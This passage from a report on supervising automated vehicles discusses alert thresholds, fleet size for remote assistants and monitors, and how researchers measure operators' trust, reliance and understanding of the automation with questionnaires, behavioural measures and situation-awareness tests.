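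The text message had the strongest effect. Participants provided help 92% of the time when the car asked for it, and left the car alone 94% of the time when it did not ask. If people nearly always do what the message suggests, a monitor may add little, because software could send the requests straight to an assistant. A monitor is most useful when a car needs help and does not ask for it. The 94% figure cannot show how well participants handled those stops, because it combines them with ordinary stops, where leaving the car alone was right.

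More than half of the unnecessary interventions (54%) happened while passengers were getting in or out. These stops lasted 45 seconds on average, and nothing on the screen showed whether the passengers were making progress. One participant began to doubt that the stop was deliberate and suspected a malfunction. Participants suggested adding a camera inside the car or more messages. A message such as "door open, second passenger boarding" would explain the delay better than a colour, though the university also reports that participants found too many messages distracting.

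### How many alerts are real

Even a fairly accurate alert system gives mostly false alerts if few vehicles need help. Suppose a fleet makes 500 stops and 10 of them need a person. A system that catches 90% of those 10 and also fires on 10% of the other 490 gives 9 true alerts and 49 false ones.

Share of alerts that are real = true alerts ÷ all alerts = 9 ÷ 58 = 16%

Only about one alert in six is for a vehicle that needs help. The designer can change this proportion by moving the threshold, the estimated probability of needing help at which the alert fires. In the table, the low threshold catches every vehicle that needs help but also fires on 30% of the other stops. The high threshold catches 70% of the vehicles that need help and fires on 2% of the other stops. The last column assumes that each alert takes 13 seconds to check, the average response time in the Coventry study.

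| Threshold | Vehicles needing help that trigger an alert | False alerts | Real alerts | Time to check them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 of 10 | 147 | 1 in 16 | 34 minutes |
| Middle | 9 of 10 | 49 | 1 in 6 | 13 minutes |
| High | 7 of 10 | 10 | 2 in 5 | 4 minutes |

Moving from the middle threshold to the low one finds one more vehicle and adds 98 false alerts. That is worthwhile only if missing the vehicle would be worse than making 98 needless checks. This is probably true for a car on a level crossing but not for one parked at the kerb, so a single threshold for all places is a poor choice.

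The best threshold also depends on the size of the fleet. Suppose each vehicle stops 20 times an hour. Five vehicles take five hours to make 500 stops, so a monitor can easily spend 34 minutes on the alerts that the low threshold produces. Forty vehicles make 500 stops in less than 38 minutes, so the low threshold would leave almost no time for anything else. With that fleet, the middle threshold would take about a third of the monitor's time.

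As driving software improves and fewer stops need help, a larger share of the alerts are false. If only 2 of the 500 stops need help and the alert is as accurate as before, about one alert in 29 is real. Monitors may then dismiss alerts without looking, much as Endsley's automation conundrum predicts. Moving the alert threshold only trades false alerts against missed vehicles. To reduce both, the software needs more information, such as whether a door is open or whether the car in front has moved.

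The 10-second rule in the Coventry study shows that a stop's length is a poor guide to whether a vehicle needs the monitor's help. If the rule flagged 68% of 500 real stops, it would turn 340 borders amber, but at most 10 of those vehicles would need help.

### Which alert to answer first

When several alerts arrive together, the operator needs to know what order to handle them in. In *Exploring Remote Operation of Heavy Vehicles* (Andersson, Rizgary and colleagues, 2023), 15 employees of the truck maker Scania each oversaw ten simulated trucks running between two freight hubs. They gave trucks permission for unusual manoeuvres and sometimes drove one remotely. In one event, a bathtub blocked part of the road, and the truck requested permission to cross the edge line to get past.

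Each alert came with a sound and appeared in three places. The copy at the top of the screen disappeared after a few seconds to avoid distracting the operator, while a list kept every alert until the participant had dealt with it. Several participants still missed alerts, and several wanted the system to show which alert justified dropping their current task. Participants thought they could monitor ten trucks if nothing else was going on, but worried about several problems happening at once. Some were bored, although the session lasted only about an hour and a half.

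A truck's own data are not enough to rank its problem. A truck that breaks down at the entrance to a hub holds up the trucks behind it, while one in a lay-by holds up nobody. A simple ranking could use

Priority = probability of needing help × number of vehicles held up

A truck in a lay-by with a 90% probability of needing help scores 0.9 (0.9 × 1 truck). A truck with a 30% probability that blocks the entrance, with four others behind it, scores 1.5 (0.3 × 5 trucks) and should come first. Danger to people would have to override this ranking.

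The participants preferred a diagram of the time gaps between trucks over a map, because their task was to keep the flow even. On the map, a truck moving slowly through a hub could look close to its destination when it was still many minutes away. The participants also wanted to see how changing one truck would affect the rest of the fleet. This is level 3 situation awareness for a whole operation, which a separate explanation for each vehicle cannot provide.

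### One agent for 43 cars

The limit of five looks hard to reconcile with robotaxi services. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that, as of 17 February 2026, about 70 remote agents were on duty at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is about one agent for every 43 cars, though some of the cars will be parked or charging.

The figures do not conflict, because the jobs are different. The Coventry participants watched every car all the time, while Waymo's agents only answer requests, one car at a time. The size of a monitor's fleet depends on how quickly they can check all the vehicles, while the number of cars per agent depends on how often the cars ask and how long each answer takes:

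Share of time an agent is busy = cars per agent × requests per car per hour × hours per request

If each of 43 cars asked for help once an hour and each request took 30 seconds, the agent would be busy 36% of the time. If each car asked three times an hour, the cars would need 64 minutes of help every hour, and the queue would keep growing.

Waymo has not disclosed how often its cars request help, but its other figures limit how much time agents can spend on each ride. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week. Waymo gives more than 400,000 rides a week, so agents can spend at most about 106 seconds on each ride on average. The real figure must be lower, because agents also wait for requests. The 70 also include the Event Response Team, which handles crashes and works with the emergency services. According to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers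 in US robotaxi operations*, only this team can move a stopped car.

An average is a poor guide to the worst hour. If a storm or a failed set of traffic lights made 300 cars ask for help in the same minute, and 70 agents took 30 seconds over each, the last cars would wait two minutes for an agent. The interface would need to sort the cars by urgency, as it would for a monitor. It could also group cars with the same problem, so that an agent who has understood one blocked junction can answer for all the cars there, after checking that their situations match.

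### After the agent opens a request

An assistant who opens a request knows which car needs help but hasn't seen what led to the request. In *Visualizing Detection Algorithms of Highly Automated Vehicles*, Brandt, Brandenburg and colleagues (2025) tested whether marking what the car has detected would help, and found no clear benefit. They showed 114 people online videos of seven situations in which an automated car came to a safe stop. One group saw boxes around vehicles and pedestrians, another saw the vehicles and pedestrians coloured in, a third saw both, and a fourth saw the plain video.

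Ratings of understanding, situation awareness and trust did not differ significantly between the groups. Complacency, the tendency to neglect supervision, differed slightly overall, but no two groups differed significantly. The paper's discussion describes complacency as lowest with coloured objects, but its results table gives that group the highest score.

Such markings may still be useful to an assistant despite these results. The simulated car detected everything correctly, so the markings mostly repeated what viewers could already see. Viewers also had no decision to make, and each video ended when the car stopped. The markings would matter most when one is missing, for example around a cyclist half hidden by a van. Brandt and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Schrank and colleagues in which added visual cues improved assistants' awareness in fog or rain, where the camera image alone shows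 less.

The assistant then has to respond to the car. *Interaction Methods for Teleoperation*, by Nick, Käppler and Deml at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, compared three ways of doing this with 18 participants. Participants could classify the obstacle as "free", "static object" or "dynamic object", draw a path around it, or tap a series of waypoints. Each participant used all three methods on the same six filmed situations.

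| Method | Average time | Workload (1–21) |
|---|---|---|
| Classify the obstacle | 28 s | 5.0 |
| Draw a path | 34 s | 6.9 |
| Set waypoints | 36 s | 6.2 |

The differences in time were not statistically significant. According to the paper's abstract, the differences in workload were not significant either, but the results show that participants found classifying significantly less demanding than either of the other methods. They liked waypoints least, partly because it was unclear how many to set and how far apart to place them.

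Pressing one of three buttons takes a second or two, so people probably spent most of the 28 seconds understanding the scene. A faster input method would therefore save little time, while a clearer display of the scene could save more. Classifying is also the method most like answering the question in Austin, where one wrong word sent the car past the school bus. In the Karlsruhe study, a wrong answer had no consequences, so the low workload does not show that people classified obstacles carefully or correctly.

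All 18 participants rated the front view 7 out of 7 for relevance. The mirrors scored 5.0, the car's speed 2.6, information about its sensors 2.4 and the map 1.7. The sensors never failed in the study, and no task involved the passengers, so these ratings could change in real operations. The researchers also tracked participants' eyes but did not report where they looked, so it is unclear whether participants used the information they rated as relevant.

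### What experts would keep on the screen

Researchers at the Technical University of Munich asked what information a remote assistant needs at each stage of a request. In *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (Wolf, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025), nine experts rated 57 kinds of information as irrelevant (0), nice to have (1) or necessary (2). Four rated them for remote assistance and five for remote driving.

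For the period when the assistant is helping the car, the four experts gave 2.0 each to the video, the car's speed and the display of who is in control. They gave 1.75 each to the car's planned path and a predicted collision. An explanation of the software's behaviour scored only 0.5 and a confidence value 0.75, and the researchers left both out of their design.

This rating is surprisingly low for information that explanation interfaces are meant to provide. But the experts were rating what should always be on the screen, and an explanation may be more useful if it appears briefly with the car's request. A planned path and a predicted collision are also explanations in a broad sense, since they show what the car will do and what could go wrong. With only four experts, one different opinion can move a rating by up to half a point.

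The researchers then built two versions of the display. One always showed everything, while the other, adaptive version showed less when the car drove itself and added the rest when the car needed help. Thirty-six people tried both in an online mock-up, guiding a car along a street by clicking on photographs. They rated the adaptive version more usable (77 against 69 out of 100) and finished faster with it (65 seconds against 77), but they always used it second, so practice could explain both results. A third of them saw no difference between the versions.

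Even so, a display that hides details suits an operator who switches between vehicles. The operator doesn't need most of the details of a car that is driving normally, and hiding them makes a request easier to notice. The important items should stay in the same place when the display changes, because an operator who has to search for the car's planned path loses the time saved by the simpler screen.

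### The dispute over scaling

Remote operation saves money only if one person can serve many vehicles. *What Is Worse than a Back-Seat Driver?* (Bogg, Birrell and colleagues, 2026), a review of the research, argues against assuming that this is possible. Some commercial models have one remote operator supervise more than 30 vehicles, assuming that this person can easily replace the safety drivers on board. The review argues that the job changes when it moves to a control room, because connection delays and divided attention reduce situation awareness, add to workload and leave less capacity to intervene in time. It calls on companies and regulators to ask under what conditions remote operation is appropriate, instead of whether it is technically possible, and to limit or avoid some remote roles.

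In *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, the safety engineer Phil Koopman calls the industry's account of remote assistance a way to avoid accountability for removing safety drivers too early. He also points out that Waymo's assistants appear to help decide what colour a traffic light is, a judgement that safety can depend on.

Waymo replies that its agents do not replace a safety driver, because the software drives and may reject their advice. The newsletter Changing Lanes defends the company similarly, saying that if the guidance does not match what the car detects, the car can request guidance again or refuse it and stay in a safe state. The newsletter compares the agents to air traffic controllers, but the comparison is poor because controllers, unlike the agents, watch their aircraft continuously. Waymo rejects a similar comparison with aircraft dispatchers for the same reason.

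The reply works if a car is safe while it waits. In that case, the number of cars per agent mainly affects how long passengers and other traffic are delayed, and one agent for 43 cars may be reasonable. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey questions whether waiting cars are safe. Several companies told the office that their cars often pull over if they cannot reach an operator in time, but a car may need guidance to get off the road.

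The reply is weaker when a car misreads a scene with full confidence, because it then sends no request. Adding agents who only answer requests would not help, and adding monitors would help only if each watched few enough cars to notice the error. The Coventry experiment provides no evidence that one monitor could catch such errors across 30 cars, since its largest fleet had nine.

Companies whose operators only answer requests from cars could settle much of the argument with their own records. The useful figures are how often cars request help, how long they wait in the busiest hour, how often the answer is wrong, and how many serious driving errors happen without a request. The last figure matters most for safety but is the hardest to collect, because someone has to search recordings of cars that never requested help.

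## Measure trust and reliance

A questionnaire measures an operator's attitude to the system, and a count of overrides measures behaviour. Suppose two remote assistants each approve 95 of the 100 plans their cars propose, one because the plans seem good and the other because there is no time to check. Their override counts are the same, and only a questionnaire would reveal the difference. Neither measure shows whether the trust is deserved, so researchers also need to know which plans were safe. If all 100 were safe, both assistants were wrong to reject five, and if 10 were dangerous, both approved at least five of those.

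### The main questionnaires

The most widely used trust questionnaire, usually known as the Jian scale, first appeared in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, a 1998 report for the US Air Force by Jian, Bisantz and colleagues. Jian, Bisantz and Drury published it as a journal article in 2000. Later questionnaires include Moritz Körber's Trust in Automation questionnaire (2018) and the Situational Trust Scale for Automated Driving (STS-AD) by Brittany Holthausen and colleagues (2020). Some researchers instead ask a single question repeatedly during the drive.

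| Questionnaire | Items and answers | Scoring | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jian scale | 12 statements, such as "I am confident in the system" and "The system is deceptive", rated 1–7 | Reverse the five negative items, then average all 12 | After a block of driving |
| Körber | 19 statements rated 1–5, on reliability, predictability, familiarity, the developers' intentions, the tendency to trust machines, and trust itself | Average each topic separately | Tendency to trust before the study, the rest after |
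| STS-AD | 6 statements about one situation, rated 1–7 | Reverse the negative items, then average | Straight after a scene |
| Single question | For example, current trust in the automation from 0 to 100 | Use the rating itself | During the drive |

Körber's questionnaire separates trust from the beliefs that may produce it, but only two of its 19 items are about trust itself. A researcher who averages all 19 could conclude that a display raised trust when it only made the car easier to predict.

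The STS-AD suits studies where trust should change from one scene to the next. However, one item is about how risky the situation was, so the score can fall in a dangerous scene that the car handles well. Another item compares the car's driving with the driver's own, so two people who trust the car equally can get different scores if one rates her own driving more highly. The items would also need rewording for ship supervisors or remote assistants.

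### How sound is the Jian scale?

Jian and colleagues wanted to base their scale on data instead of theory. They collected 96 words related to trust or distrust, with help from seven graduate students of linguistics and English. 120 people then rated how closely each word was related to trust or distrust. Some thought of trust between people, some of trust in automated systems and some of trust in general. In a third step, participants judged how similar pairs of words were. The researchers clustered the words by similarity and based the scale's 12 statements on those clusters.

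An expert review in the HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation* (2025) notes that the developers did not report how they turned the words into statements, and that it is unclear whether they tested the statements. The clusters behind the scale also seem to match those for trust between people. This might explain why the scale includes items about deception and integrity, which are a poor fit for a lane-keeping system.

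The scale may also make systems look more trusted than they are. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’*, found that it is skewed towards positive ratings. The bias matters most when a designer treats a certain score as proof that operators trust the system. Comparing two displays is safer because the bias probably affects both. But if most ratings are already near the top of the scale, a real improvement may not show.

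*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025) assesses the Jian scale more favourably. In two online studies with 270 people each, participants read a short description of an AI system, such as a self-driving car, and then filled in the scale. Average trust was 1.6 standard deviations higher when the description said the car performed well than when it said the car performed badly. The scores also predicted whether people intended to use the system, even after the researchers controlled for age, gender, education, general tendency to trust and the version of the description.

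This shows that the scale detects large differences between systems, but not that it predicts what operators do, because nobody in these studies used a system. McGrath and colleagues call for studies of actual behaviour. Participants also rated their trust and their intentions within minutes of each other, so someone who liked the description could simply have given high ratings to both.

### Is distrust the opposite of trust?

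Jian and colleagues concluded that distrust is the opposite of trust, because the words most closely related to trust were the least related to distrust. For trust in automated systems, the correlation between the two sets of ratings was −0.95, where −1 would mean perfect opposites. If they are right, one score is enough to measure both.

However, that correlation is between words rather than people, so it shows that "reliable" and "deceptive" have opposite meanings, but an operator can still consider a system reliable and be wary of it. When researchers analyse people's answers to the finished scale, they tend to find two related groups of items, one positive and one negative. McGrath and colleagues found this and cite two earlier analyses with similar results.

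The two groups of items could still result from how the items are worded. Some people agree with most statements regardless of content, and others overlook that a statement is negative. Either habit makes negative items correlate with each other even if they measure the same attitude as the positive ones. McGrath and colleagues could not rule this out. To test it, researchers would need positively and negatively worded items for both trust and distrust, which would separate the effect of wording from that of meaning.

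Until someone settles the question, it is sensible to report separate scores for the positive and negative items as well as the overall score. Suppose an operator gives all seven positive statements a 6 and all five negative ones a 5. Reversing the negative ratings turns each 5 into a 3, so the overall score is (7 × 6 + 5 × 3) ÷ 12 = 4.75. An operator who is lukewarm about everything could get the same score. The first operator thinks the system usually works but is still wary of it. That is a good attitude for a supervisor, but the scale counts the wariness as a lack of trust.

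### Fewer questions, asked more often

Twelve statements take too long to answer in the middle of a drive, so McGrath and colleagues developed a version with three, which cover confidence in the system, its reliability and whether the person can trust it. The short version distinguished good from bad systems and predicted intentions about as well as the full scale. In the two studies that compared them, each of 362 people answered only one of the two versions. Both studies used only descriptions of a virtual assistant, so the short version still needs to be tested for vehicles. It also cannot separate trust from a habit of agreeing, because all three statements are positive.

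A single question interrupts even less. In *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, Jeevanandam and Jain (2025) paused a simulated drive at red lights and stop signs and asked, "What is your current level of trust in the automation?" Participants answered from 0 to 100 in steps of five, and also rated their mental workload and the risk of an accident.

Single-question trust ratings repeated during a drive can show when trust changes, which a questionnaire at the end cannot. But a single answer contains more random error than an average of several, and researchers cannot check it against other questions about trust. Asking repeatedly may also change the trust being measured. A driver who has just been asked whether she trusts the car may watch it more closely at the next junction. A comparison group that answers only at the end would show whether the questions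 had this effect.

### Record trust before the study

People start with very different levels of trust. In *Experimental trust dynamics modelling in supervised autonomous ship navigation* (Song, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2025), 26 seafarers rated their trust in a simulated autonomous ship. The ship's manoeuvres, the stage of the encounter and the participants' backgrounds together accounted for 34% of the variation in the ratings. Lasting differences between individuals that these factors did not explain accounted for another 43%.

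Such differences can easily hide a display's effect or be mistaken for one. Suppose trust varies between people with a standard deviation of 20 points out of 100, and a study has 20 people in each of two groups. The difference between the group averages then has a standard error of √(20² ÷ 20 + 20² ÷ 20) = 6.3 points, even before anyone has seen a display. If ratings before and after the study correlate at 0.7, adjusting for the earlier rating reduces the standard error to about 4.5 points, roughly the same reduction as doubling the number of participants.

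To find out what else to record, Kaufman, Lee and colleagues surveyed 1,457 young adults, most of them from one US university, for *Predicting Trust In Autonomous Vehicles* (2025). They combined ten items into a trust score, split people into high-trust and low-trust groups, and trained machine-learning models to predict each person's group from 130 other measures.

| Information given to the model | Correct predictions (guessing would give 50%) |
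|---|---|
| All 130 measures | 85.8% |
| Only perceived risks and benefits | 84.6% |
| Everything except perceived risks and benefits | 73.8% |

Personality, culture and driving style mattered little. Without the risks and benefits, the best predictors included trust in technology companies and carmakers.

The high accuracy is partly circular because some predictors measured nearly the same opinions as the trust score. The score included whether autonomous vehicles are dangerous and whether using one is a good idea, while the predictors included whether the vehicles reduce accidents and how their risks compare with their benefits. The survey was also about riding in a fully autonomous car, so it does not show how much an operator would rely on one. The results still give researchers a good reason to replace a long personality test with questions about perceived risks and benefits, experience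 with automation and trust in the companies behind it.

A question about trust in other people is less useful. McGrath and colleagues found that trust in people was mostly unrelated to trust in the AI systems they described, while a general tendency to trust machines was usually related to it.

What participants already know about the system can also affect their trust. According to *Building Trust in Highly Automated and Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), even small errors that do not affect overall performance lower reported trust, but there is evidence that they have much less effect on people who knew the system's limits beforehand. If only one group learns from its display that the car handles fog badly, and its trust holds steady after an error, researchers will not know whether the display or the knowledge was responsible. Giving both groups the same briefing avoids this problem.

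### What operators do

Behaviour can reveal reliance without interrupting the operator, but every behavioural measure also responds to things other than trust.

| Measure | Usual sign of more trust | What else can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of advice | More acceptance | Time pressure, the effort of overriding, the operator's own opinion |
| Overrides and takeovers | Fewer, or later | Driving skill, enjoyment of driving, instructions and rewards |
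| Time with the automation on | More | Fatigue, other tasks, curiosity about the system |
| Checking the road, radar or sensor data | Less | Boredom, poor visibility, a display that attracts attention |

Jeevanandam and Jain's experiment shows how instructions can affect reliance. They told participants to be ready to take control at all times and promised $5 for a trip without accidents or traffic violations, so that a crash would cost them money. Everyone received the $5 in the end. A driver who trusted the car might still have taken over near roadworks to protect the bonus. Drivers with nothing to lose might instead let the automation continue just to see what it would do.

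Acceptance also does not always show reliance, because an operator may accept a recommendation to turn the ship to starboard when they would have done so anyway. To separate agreement from reliance, researchers can ask for the operator's choice before showing the advice, then count how often the operator changes the choice. This works for a ship supervisor with 20 minutes to decide, but not for a driver with two seconds. Choosing first also makes the operator think harder than usual, which may reduce reliance.

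Less checking is not always a good sign. In the experiment with the heartbeat display, drivers looked at the road more when the display showed high uncertainty, which was the right response. If fewer glances had counted as success, a display that let drivers keep searching for targets on the tablet would have seemed better. Researchers should therefore compare checking when the automation handles the situation well with checking when it may fail.

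### Count right and wrong advice separately

Suppose an operator receives 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. The table compares the outcomes with two displays, assuming that an operator who rejects wrong advice always makes the right decision.

| | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted, of 80 | 76 | 72 |
| Wrong advice accepted, of 20 | 14 | 6 |
| Right decisions | 76 + 6 = 82 | 72 + 14 = 86 |
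| Over-reliance | 70% | 30% |
| Under-reliance | 5% | 10% |

Over-reliance means accepting advice that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting advice that is right:

- Over-reliance = wrong advice accepted ÷ all wrong advice
- Under-reliance = right advice rejected ÷ all right advice

Display B leads to four more correct decisions than display A and cuts the acceptance of wrong advice by more than half. But the operator accepts 90 recommendations with A and only 78 with B, and may well report less trust with B, so a designer who looked only at the questionnaire or the total acceptance would choose A.

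With B, the operator rejects four more correct recommendations but follows eight fewer wrong ones. B is therefore the better display unless rejecting a correct recommendation does more than twice as much harm as following a wrong one. That is unlikely if the rejection only delays a car and following the wrong recommendation could cause a collision.

Calibrated trust requires the operator to accept right advice much more often than wrong advice. The gap in acceptance rates is 25 percentage points with display A (95% against 70%) and 60 with display B (90% against 30%). An overall acceptance rate that matches the system's reliability is not enough, because an operator could reach it by accepting recommendations at random. An operator who accepted 80 of the 100 recommendations at random would, on average, make 68 right decisions, by accepting 64 right recommendations and rejecting 4 wrong ones.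 That is fewer than with either display and fewer than the 80 from accepting everything.

A driver who supervises the automation receives no separate recommendations, so researchers have to divide the drive into scenes. Leaving the automation on in a scene it cannot handle counts as over-reliance, and taking over in a scene it would have handled counts as under-reliance. In a simulator, researchers know which scenes the automation can handle because they programmed them. On a real road, an override prevents anyone from seeing what the car would have done. Engineers can replay the scene in simulation with the automation left on, but the result depends on how realistically the simulated road users behave.

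### Signals from the body

Heart rate, skin conductance and brain activity change from moment to moment, and researchers can record them without questioning the driver. Song and colleagues describe earlier studies that used such signals to track trust, but none of these signals responds only to trust. Sweat makes skin conduct electricity better, and people sweat more when they are alarmed for any reason. A driver's skin conductance may rise because she doubts the car, or because a lorry has pulled out, even though she fully expects the car to brake.

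Eye movements are also an ambiguous measure of trust. A driver who looks at the road more often may trust the car less or may be in heavier traffic. Song and colleagues mention eye tracking as a way to infer trust, but the example they give used it to estimate workload.

A convincing test would change only how reliable the automation has been and keep the traffic, task and danger constant. If the signal still differed, trust would be a more likely explanation. But a driver may also be more anxious after seeing the car fail, so researchers would need ratings of both anxiety and trust. For now, these signals are more useful for finding when something changed than for measuring how much an operator trusts the system.

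### Trust during a ship encounter

Song and colleagues studied how trust changes while an autonomous ship avoids a collision. Their participants, who included captains, officers and pilots, sat in a realistic ship simulator and watched a 225 m bulk carrier meet a container ship approaching from the right. The researchers told them that the bulk carrier was autonomous, but a hidden, experienced operator steered it by fixed rules. It turned right early, at the usual time or at the last moment, or it turned left at the usual time. The left turn broke the collision regulations, but the ships never collided.

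After each run, participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 for five stages: the start, normal sailing, the decision to avoid the other ship, the manoeuvre and the end. Trust was stable at first, fell at the decision stage, stayed low during the manoeuvre and partly recovered afterwards. Participants also trusted the ship more when it turned right at the usual time than when it turned left.

The paper's abstract calls the fall "sharp", but the average ratings for the five stages only ranged from 3.62 to 3.94, about a third of a point on a seven-point scale and roughly a fifth of the standard deviation between ratings. The results also did not show that the pattern over the five stages depended on the ship's manoeuvre. Trust may therefore have fallen because the situation had become dangerous, whether or not the ship was handling it correctly. Calibrated trust would have fallen much more for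 the illegal left turn than for the normal right turn.

Participants also rated all five stages after seeing how the run ended. Someone who had just watched the ship turn the wrong way may have remembered having doubts from the start. Pausing the simulation for one question at each stage would avoid this but would interrupt the encounter.

The study has a wording problem similar to the Jian scale's. The researchers also asked about five aspects of trust and found that answers to four of the questions grouped together, while answers about safety did not group with them. They concluded that people judge the system's competence and the safety of the situation separately. But the safety question was about how *unsafe* participants felt, while the other four were worded positively, so the wording may partly explain the separate result for safety.

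Participants could not intervene, so the study did not measure reliance. A supervisor who rates trust a third of a point lower might still let every manoeuvre continue.

### A model that predicts takeovers

Jeevanandam and Jain connected ratings with behaviour by building a separate model for each driver. It updates the driver's trust once a second:

Next trust = a × present trust + b × roadworks + c

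Trust runs from 0 to 1, and the roadworks variable is 1 inside a construction zone and 0 elsewhere. The value a sets how slowly trust changes, b sets the effect of the roadworks, and c allows for a gradual drift. Perceived risk and workload have equations of the same form. The model predicts that the driver will use the automation if trust is above a personal threshold, perceived risk is below its own personal threshold, or workload is above its own.

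A hypothetical driver has a = 0.98, b = −0.004, c = 0.014 and a trust threshold of 0.6. Her perceived risk is never low enough, and her workload never high enough, to make her use the automation, so whether she uses it depends only on her trust. On an ordinary road, her trust settles at 0.014 ÷ (1 − 0.98) = 0.7, and she leaves the automation on. In roadworks, her trust moves towards (0.014 − 0.004) ÷ (1 − 0.98) = 0.5. It drops below 0.6 after 35 seconds, and she takes over. If the roadworks last a minute, her trust falls to 0.56 by the end, and she switches the automation back on 17 seconds later.

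The threshold makes ratings from different people easier to compare. A driver who rates her trust at 60 but uses the automation only above 70 will drive herself, while one who rates it at 50 and has a threshold of 40 will let the car drive, despite the lower rating.

Jeevanandam and Jain fitted the model to data from 16 drivers aged 19 to 31, who could switch a simulated Level 3 car's automation on and off. On average, trust fell in roadworks while perceived risk and workload rose. Trust tended to change most slowly and perceived risk fastest. For most drivers, trust, perceived risk or both determined when they used the automation.

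The model matched the use of the automation more than 80% of the time for 13 of the 16 drivers. But for three of those 13 it never predicted a change, so its accuracy only reflects how consistently they left the automation on or off. In a harder test, the researchers fitted the model to the first half of a drive and predicted the second half, using the seven drivers whose data it had fitted best. It was more than 80% accurate for four of them, but only 41% and 36% accurate for two others. One reason for the low accuracy is that some ratings hardly changed in the first half, which left little variation to fit the model to.

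If such predictions improve, a car could give an earlier takeover warning to a driver whose trust is far above her threshold, because she is probably paying less attention. The car would have to estimate her trust without stopping at every junction to ask, and the researchers plan to try eye tracking and heart rate for this. They also need data from automation that makes mistakes. In their experiment, the car could complete the whole route without an error, although the drivers did not know this. The model has therefore not been tested on how trust changes after a failure, and the researchers could not observe over-reliance.

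## Measure interpretability

An operator can trust a vehicle without understanding it, or wrongly believe they understand it. Researchers use "interpretability" for three different results: people say they understand the vehicle, answer questions about it correctly, or make better decisions with it. A display can achieve one of these without the others.

Suppose an automated car slows down beside a row of parked vehicles and the windscreen displays "slowing for pedestrian". The driver may sincerely say that she understands the car without knowing whether it would have slowed for someone walking away from the road, or whether it has detected a second pedestrian further on. Even if she knew both, she might look up too late to brake.

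People's ratings of their own understanding can rise without any gain in knowledge, partly because they can't take into account what they failed to notice, and partly because a short, fluent explanation feels complete. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then had them write down how the devices worked. People gave lower ratings after trying to explain the devices. Researchers can use this method by asking operators to explain the car's last manoeuvre before rating how well they understand it.

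People who answer questions about a system correctly may still make poor decisions with it. In 2020, Zana Buçinca and colleagues compared a task in which people predicted an AI system's output with one in which they made decisions with its help. The results of the prediction task did not carry over to the decisions, and people's ratings did not predict how well they decided. The decisions were about the fat content of meals, so the mismatch may be larger or smaller for vehicles, but it is a good reason to measure predictions, decisions and ratings.

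### Ask people whether they understand

Four questionnaires measure what people believe they understand. Robert Hoffman and colleagues published the Explanation Satisfaction Scale in 2018, and Andreas Holzinger and colleagues published the System Causability Scale, intended for medicine, in 2020. Tim Schrills, Thomas Franke and colleagues developed the Subjective Information Processing Awareness (SIPA) scale. The oldest is SART, which R. M. Taylor designed for aircrew in 1990.

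| Questionnaire | Items | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation Satisfaction Scale | 8 statements rated 1–5, for example that the explanation is detailed enough, seems complete and shows how accurate the system is | Average |
| System Causability Scale | 10 statements rated 1–5, for example that the person needed no help to understand the explanations and found no inconsistencies between them | Sum ÷ 50 |
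| SIPA scale | Statements rated 1–6, on whether the person could see what information the system collected, understand how it used the information and foresee the result | Average |
| SART | 10 ratings from 1 to 7: three on the demands of the situation, four on the attention the person could supply, three on understanding | Understanding − (demand − supply) |

Scores on the System Causability Scale are easy to misread. Because the lowest rating is 1, the lowest possible score is 0.2, and someone who chooses the middle answer every time scores 0.6. One item is about whether the user could change the level of detail, which makes sense for a doctor at a desk but would lower the score of a good windscreen display that a driver has two seconds to read.

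The SIPA scale fits vehicles best because its three topics resemble Endsley's three levels of situation awareness, applied to the system instead of the road. Its weakness is that people can agree that a result was foreseeable without ever having tried to predict one.

SART's total score combines a driver's understanding of a situation with the demands it makes on her attention and the attention she supplies. Suppose she gives 5 for each of the three understanding items and each of the four supply items on both a clear road and a foggy one, so understanding is 15 and supply is 20. If she rates the clear road 2 on each of the three demand items, her total is 15 − (6 − 20) = 29. If she rates the foggy road 5 on each, it is 15 − (15 − 20) = 20. Her total drops by nine points although she reports understanding both situations equally well. Researchers who use SART should therefore report its three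 parts as well as the total.

### Ask questions that have right answers

Researchers can use Endsley's SAGAT to test what people know. They freeze the simulation, blank the screens, ask a few questions and then resume. The timing of the freezes should be random so that participants cannot prepare for them.

Suppose an automated car in a simulation is driving at 40 km/h towards a parked van. A pedestrian is standing at the kerb, half hidden behind the van, and the car slows to 20 km/h. Researchers freeze the simulation just before the car reaches the van.

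| Awareness level | Question | Right answer | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: perceiving | "Where is the person nearest to your car's path?" | At the kerb, behind the van | On the opposite pavement; on a crossing ahead; nobody is near |
| 2: understanding | "Why is your car driving at its present speed?" | Someone it can only partly see may step out | The speed limit has changed; the van is pulling out; the car in front is braking |
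| 3: projecting | "If the person stays at the kerb, what will your car do next?" | Pass the van slowly, then speed up | Stop beside the van; speed up at once; ask you to take over |

The wording and order of the questions matter because one question can reveal the answer to another. An inattentive driver would learn from "Why did your car slow down?" that it had slowed. The level 3 question reveals the person at the kerb, so it has to come last.

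Four other tests suit the same scene:

- Predict the next action. The researchers stop the scene just before the car slows, offer several possible actions and record the participant's choice. Then they let the scene run and compare. The set of scenes needs a balance of actions, because if the car simply carries on in eight scenes out of ten, a participant who always answers "carry on" scores 80%.
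- Change one fact. Participants say whether the car would still have slowed if the van had not been there. To get the right answer, engineers remove the van from the simulation and run the driving software again.
- Spot a wrong decision. The researchers mix scenes in which the car acts correctly with scenes in which it has, for example, missed the pedestrian and keeps its speed. They count the errors participants catch and the correct actions they wrongly reject.
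- Time to comprehend. A clock starts when the display appears. The participant presses a key once they understand it, the display disappears, and the question follows. Without this step, people could press the key early and go on reading while they answer.

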